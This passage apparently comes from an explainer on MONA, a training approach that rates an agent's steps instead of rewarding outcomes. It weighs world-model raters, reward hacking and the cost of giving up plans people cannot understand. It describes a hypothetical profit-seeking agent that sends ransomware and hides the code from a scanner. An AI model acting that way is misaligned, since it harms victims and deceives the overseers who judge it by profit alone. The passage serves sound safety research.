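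Suppose a separate program plays the two-step task 1,000 times, choosing each action by coin toss. It will play "odd" about 500 times, then "follow-up" in about 250 of those. A predictor that learned only the average return from each first step would value "odd" at 6, the same as "safe". A world model would learn what every action leads to, so a rater who searched through it would find the payoff of 10 and give "odd" that score. The agent could then learn to play "odd" without receiving any reward based on what happened later in its own episode.

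The rater would have rejected this plan without the data, but did not need any explanation from the agent. So step approval can teach a plan that nobody foresaw without using outcome reward, provided that someone or something has already tried the plan's parts and the rater can use the results.

Outcome reward lets an agent gain by influencing what happens later in its episode. Rating the agent's steps with a world model trained on earlier data removes that incentive, but the agent still benefits from choosing steps that the model overrates. It may find many such steps if the model is inaccurate.

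A rater who looks only at the predicted payoff may approve a reward hack, just as any search that selects for measured payoff may. But if "odd" disables the payoff sensor, the world model may predict that too, and a rater who sees that prediction can object.

Developers could lose most of the protection if they repeatedly retrain the world model on the agent's own episodes, for the same reason that a rater should not simply trust the records of earlier agents. Training on data from other agents, or from measurements the agent can't influence, would reduce this risk.

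It is unclear whether MONA's rules allow this use of outcomes. They seem to rule out using the model's predicted payoff as the score. But Farquhar and colleagues permit large forecasting exercises, and the forecasters will know the results of many earlier plans. A rater who examines a plan with a world model and then makes their own judgement is closer to the permitted methods.

World models are also least reliable for plans unlike anything in their training data. A model trained on past drug trials might predict the effects of a slightly altered drug well, but not those of a new type of drug. The rater could approve a small trial to get better data.

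### Which plans are out of reach

The argument is easier to assess if we sort plans by when people can recognise that they are good.

| When people can recognise the plan | Example | How step approval could teach it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| On seeing the step | A research proposal the rater would not have thought of | The rater scores the proposal | The proposal only looks good |
| After an explanation | "Odd", once the agent has described "follow-up" | The rater checks the explanation | The explanation leaves out a flaw |
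| After a test | One of two possible machine settings | The rater approves the test and then uses its result | The test is unreliable, expensive or irreversible |
| Only from the final result | A long plan whose steps make sense to nobody | The rater trusts a predictor trained on earlier attempts | The plan is a reward hack |

Plans can become easier to recognise over time, as the early corner invasion did for professional Go players. The rater also doesn't need to understand everything about a step, because it only has to score the step higher than the alternatives. But if the rater scores one essential step too low, the agent may not learn an otherwise recognisable plan.

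The case for outcome reward is strongest when people can recognise a good plan only from its result, attempts take few resources, and the result is easy to measure correctly. Go meets these conditions, as do some simulated engineering problems. For example, a chip designer can measure a design's area and power consumption without being able to explain why each part of the layout is good. Developers have little reason to avoid outcome reward in such cases, because a good score is close to what they want.

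It might also be impossible to tell whether a government's 30-year plan is good until the end. But outcome reward would be little help there, because the government can't carry out thousands of such plans and wait for the results. Many of the most ambitious plans we might want from a superhuman AI are like this.

The hardest cases are in between. Developers could run many copies of a business agent for a few months and reward each for its profit. The agents might well learn strategies that no rater would have approved in advance. But they could also easily increase profit in ways the developers would not want.

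### Whether to give up incomprehensible plans

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make a profit using a computer and discovers that it can email people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. A simple scanner would probably detect the malicious code at first. If developers then used ordinary RL to penalise the agent whenever the scanner detected the code, the agent might learn to compress the code so the scanner missed it. Someone who saw only the profits might think the agent had found an excellent business strategy.

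An agent trained with MONA would have no incentive to learn harmful strategies that its rater cannot understand, but it would also miss very good strategies that the rater cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues think the balance depends on how much harm or benefit new strategies could bring and how likely training is to find each kind. Suppose that out of every 100 high-reward plans the rater cannot understand, 90 bring one unit of benefit each and the other ten are hacks. Giving up all 100 is worthwhile if the average hack does more than nine units of harm. Nobody knows these numbers for a future AI, and a single hack could do enormous harm.

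In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call giving up such plans "likely a worthwhile trade" for sufficiently superhuman systems, and say that measuring the trade-off will require more experiments. One commenter objected that even a harmless superhuman agent would routinely make plans very different from anything a human could conceive. If so, MONA could rule out many useful plans. It would rule out fewer if people could understand most of those plans once they saw them.

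David Lindner told Filan that he expects MONA to produce superhuman performance. Even if that performance falls short of the best that outcome reward could achieve, he said, it might be enough to automate AI safety research and get many of the benefits of superhuman AI with much less risk.

The language-model experiments offer limited support for this. Another commenter asked whether a MONA agent would do better than an AI overseer that chose the actions itself. One of the developers replied that the agents' true performance had improved during training in the coding and loan tasks, which suggests that they surpassed an overseer of the same ability. But the rewards also depended on whether the code passed its tests and whether the loan decision was correct, so the improvement did not come from the overseer's judgement alone. The overseer in the coding task also started out stronger than the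 agent, because of the agent's "bad programmer" prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues hope that people will support AI designed to be good enough instead of as capable as possible, as long as they still get the benefits they want. They call this "a hope and a gamble". Carlsmith worries that AIs trained only on short-term feedback may not be able to compete with AIs trained directly to pursue long-term goals. He thinks people may well build these long-term AIs even if safety research doesn't need them.
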